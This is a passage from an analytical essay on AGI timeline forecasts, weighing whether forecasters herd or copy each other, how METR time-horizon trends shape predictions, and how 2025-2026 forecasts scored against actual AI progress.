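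Six months later, the AI Futures forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Part of the gap comes from timing, and part from the LEAP question, which is about when a majority of the panel will agree and so adds a delay. But the dates are some twenty years apart, which is good evidence against wholesale copying.

It is much weaker evidence that the *changes* were independent, and Todd's argument relied on the changes. A forecaster whose date is always ten years later than someone else's can still copy every change. Testing for that requires repeated forecasts from the same people, and LEAP has some, though not for AGI dates. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, which means as important as the rise of humans. The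 experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Almost three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The superforecasters moved closer to the experts, but the result doesn't show whether they were following the experts or catching up with the same news.

### Who moved first, and after seeing what

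Forecasters might also become less independent by consulting language models, a source none of them would think to name. Spiro (2026) tested this possibility in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Three models from different companies answered 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasts, three forecasts with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones, so checking a date with three chatbots adds little to checking it with one.

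Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. Those figures do not apply to Todd's five groups, because averaging shrinks only the errors that members don't share. The averages of two groups can therefore be far more strongly correlated than two individuals are.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people's forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts had moved towards the answers the models later gave, but they had also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people can have been relying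 on chatbots for long. The result therefore supports neither copying nor independence, and the questions were not about AGI dates.

Spiro could separate following a source from following the facts because the outcomes were known. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a similar test would have to rely on the order in which forecasters changed their dates and what they had seen beforehand. If forecasters who don't read each other all change their dates within days of a new model's release, that suggests they are responding to the same evidence. If most forecasters change theirs only after a prominent forecaster publishes a new date, and nothing else has happened, that suggests copying.

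The published forecast histories are too coarse to show whether the groups copy one another. The LessWrong chart rounds every forecast to one of four dates, which hides the order in which people changed their forecasts. The Metaculus date moved almost two years earlier between March and about July 2026, but its users could have been responding to the AI Futures Project's April update, METR's May results for Anthropic's new Mythos model, or both. Even knowing the exact order would not settle the question, because the first person to move may just have read the same evidence sooner than the others. An experiment would be more convincing. Metaculus could hide the community forecast from a random half of the people who answer its AGI question, then compare how far each half moves after the next major release.

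## Todd's replies and the record of past forecasts

Todd does not appear to have answered the herding objection by name, but his articles and comments suggest two replies. One is that his case for early AGI doesn't depend on other people's forecasts. The other is that AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had persuaded one another to predict early dates. Other forecasters have proposed countering herding by having people state their own view separately from the one they reach after listening to everyone else.

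### How much Todd's case depends on forecasts

Todd made the first reply in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his 2025 article. He told the reader who had compared AI executives with tobacco executives that it seems reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. When someone objected that car makers exaggerate too, Todd said he would neither defer to company leaders completely nor ignore them, and that his argument didn't rest on their forecasts.

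Another reader cited much later dates. AI experts in one survey gave a 50% chance of AI automating all jobs by 2116, and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Todd called the superforecasters' answer "pretty weak evidence", partly because the same people had badly misjudged the growth of computing power. He also gave little weight to the researchers' forecasts, since publishing AI papers and forecasting are different skills. Critics then asked why he had opened his article with quotes from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and accused him of favouring the experts who agreed with him.

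The charge is partly fair. In his review for 80,000 Hours, Todd criticised all five groups but gave the leaders some credit for having been "among the most right about recent progress". When progress has been fast, judging forecasters this way favours whoever expected the most progress.

If Todd drops the forecasts from his argument altogether, the herding objection no longer applies. He would also have to give up the suggestion that it is significant when so many groups shorten their timelines at once, and his case would depend entirely on his reading of the technology.

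### A measure that many forecasters share

That reading relies on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. METR's time horizon has become an especially influential benchmark. It measures the length of software tasks, by how long they take a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, or 80% in a stricter version. Wiblin says the time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

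Todd used this trend in his case for AGI by 2030. The AI Futures Project called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, and built its original model around it. So when Todd's argument and the group's forecasts agree, it is partly because both use one organisation's measurements of one kind of work. If time horizons are a poor guide to AGI, both could be wrong.

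Wiblin gives four reasons for caution. METR's tasks come with clear specifications, which real work often lacks. Coding is only one part of AI research. The people whose times METR uses are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. And when AI succeeds at half of a set of tasks, it typically fails about a third of them no matter how often it tries. The forecasters who rely on the measure also know its weaknesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, which is why its authors added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

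Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. Naam linked to a post by Todd as an example of such an extrapolation. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both. Critics have also suggested that impossible tasks may distort the internal figures, but these objections would have to account for a very large gap.

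The trends therefore don't give Todd evidence separate from everyone else's. His figures on computing power don't come from METR, but they describe what goes into AI, and he still needs some measure of ability to forecast when AGI will arrive. The trends can at least be checked, since METR publishes its measurements and people like Naam can dispute them.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

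By autumn 2026, enough had happened to test some of the forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself had expected. He made his own formal forecasts somewhat hastily after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
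|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; most others expected less | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public expected much less | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
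| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

The 2054 date is the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose results are now published. It was wrong by 28 years, even though the question was about the researchers' own field.

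Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Todd judged his own forecasts better than most, but also too slow. For three of his formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and the two misses were both far too low. Of the rough figures in his March 2025 article, he thought about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He may have overshot on revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

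Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic. He wrote that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August 2026 they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. It was also too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

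### Wrong in the same direction

Todd attributed much of his error to often setting his forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a similar compromise. In January 2026, she calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend continued. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

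They had similar data and were similarly cautious about it, which was enough to make their errors dependent even if neither copied the other. The wider groups of experts, superforecasters and the public also all forecast too low on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much. Forecasts of AGI dates could likewise all be too early or all be too late.

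But the direction of these errors counts against the view that forecasters talked each other into expecting progress too soon. If they had, their short-term forecasts should have overestimated progress, but most underestimated it. Researchers and superforecasters also can't have simply adopted the company leaders' expectations, or they would have been slightly over-optimistic too.

This doesn't rule out herding, because conformity can lead people to forecast slower progress as easily as faster progress. Todd was already more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel about the two benchmarks, and his forecasts would have been even less accurate if he had moved them closer to the panel's.

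### How far to trust the scoring

Todd had taken a side in the debate he was scoring, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. To his credit, he reported his own misses prominently. But another exercise shows that "almost everyone" is too strong.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, mostly recruits from its newsletter and its followers on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity and computer use, and overestimated it on one coding benchmark, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. They expected $16 billion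 in revenue for three leading companies, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecasts were therefore roughly right about benchmarks and far too low on revenue, even though they came from enthusiasts who might be suspected of hyping each other up.

The same survey also limits what anyone can infer from a good forecasting record. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they differ over how much benchmarks reveal. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ crucially on this question, and eighteen months of test results can't settle it.

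Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may not be a general rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were nearly equally accurate on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament, but those questions covered many risks besides AI. On AI, superforecasters made some very bad forecasts. For example, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

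The philosopher Dan Williams uses this example even though he is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) accepts that the record on capabilities seems to favour people with short timelines over many of their critics. He says AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. His doubts are about how quickly AI will take over AI research, how far it will surpass people, and how soon that will transform the economy. Someone who correctly forecast maths and coding scores could still be wrong about all of these.

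### Keeping one's own view separate

In 2026, a forum debate about superforecasters turned into one about how people should share forecasts in general. The opening post argued that superforecasters' views on AI should change almost nobody's mind. Its author was willing to defer to people who have a good record on the exact subject, come from a field like mathematics that strongly selects for being right, consistently make convincing arguments, or are honest and much cleverer than the person deferring to them. The author thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI.

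The author also wanted people to state the view they hold *before* deferring to anyone, even if this made their statements less accurate on average. The author argued that when everyone adjusts to everyone else, fewer new ideas appear, and people end up with beliefs they can justify less clearly than the person who first held them. This fits the mathematics of dependent forecasts, in which a blend of estimates the listener has already heard adds little information.

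One commenter agreed that cascades of deference are harmful but doubted that private reasoning escapes the problem, because the people around us influence our starting assumptions, which counterarguments we look for and which evidence we take seriously. Two forecasters can each work out a date alone and honestly report it as their own, while both rely on assumptions they picked up from the same circle. The commenter also thought it somewhat circular to dismiss superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI, because what counts as good reasoning about AI is part of the dispute. The post's author rejected the charge of circularity but admitted to using their own views to dismiss other people's. Scoring forecasts against events, as Todd did, partly avoids this dispute because it doesn't require agreement on whose arguments are better.

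Stating two views can therefore be very useful when people notice that they are deferring, but it helps much less when they don't. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave both his own reading of the data and the slower figure he used out of deference, so a reader can see what difference the deference made. The forecaster who commented on Toby Ord's essay about timelines found the two views harder to separate.

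### Acting when experts disagree

Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing about when AI will transform the world, you should spread your probabilities over a wide range of dates. To settle on a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that your equally well-informed peers see things more clearly than you do.

He adds that individual forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest. When he wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from three to 100 years away.

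Ord's argument partly assumes that experts are independent, since it relies on different fields bringing different insights. But the herding objection weakens it less than it weakens Todd's remark about groups moving together. Copying makes forecasts cluster, so a reader who corrects for it should spread their probabilities more widely, as Ord already recommends. He could still be wrong if the experts share a blind spot, because the truth might then lie outside the range any of them takes seriously.

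Ord wants governments to give the early arrival of AGI more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. He doesn't think uncertainty entitles people to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until it is too late to prepare.

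He is less sure that people already working on AI risk should move further in that direction, and worries that some may be betting on early dates instead of guarding against them. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord gives transformative AI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. That leaves the book with about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so he thinks it can still be worth writing.
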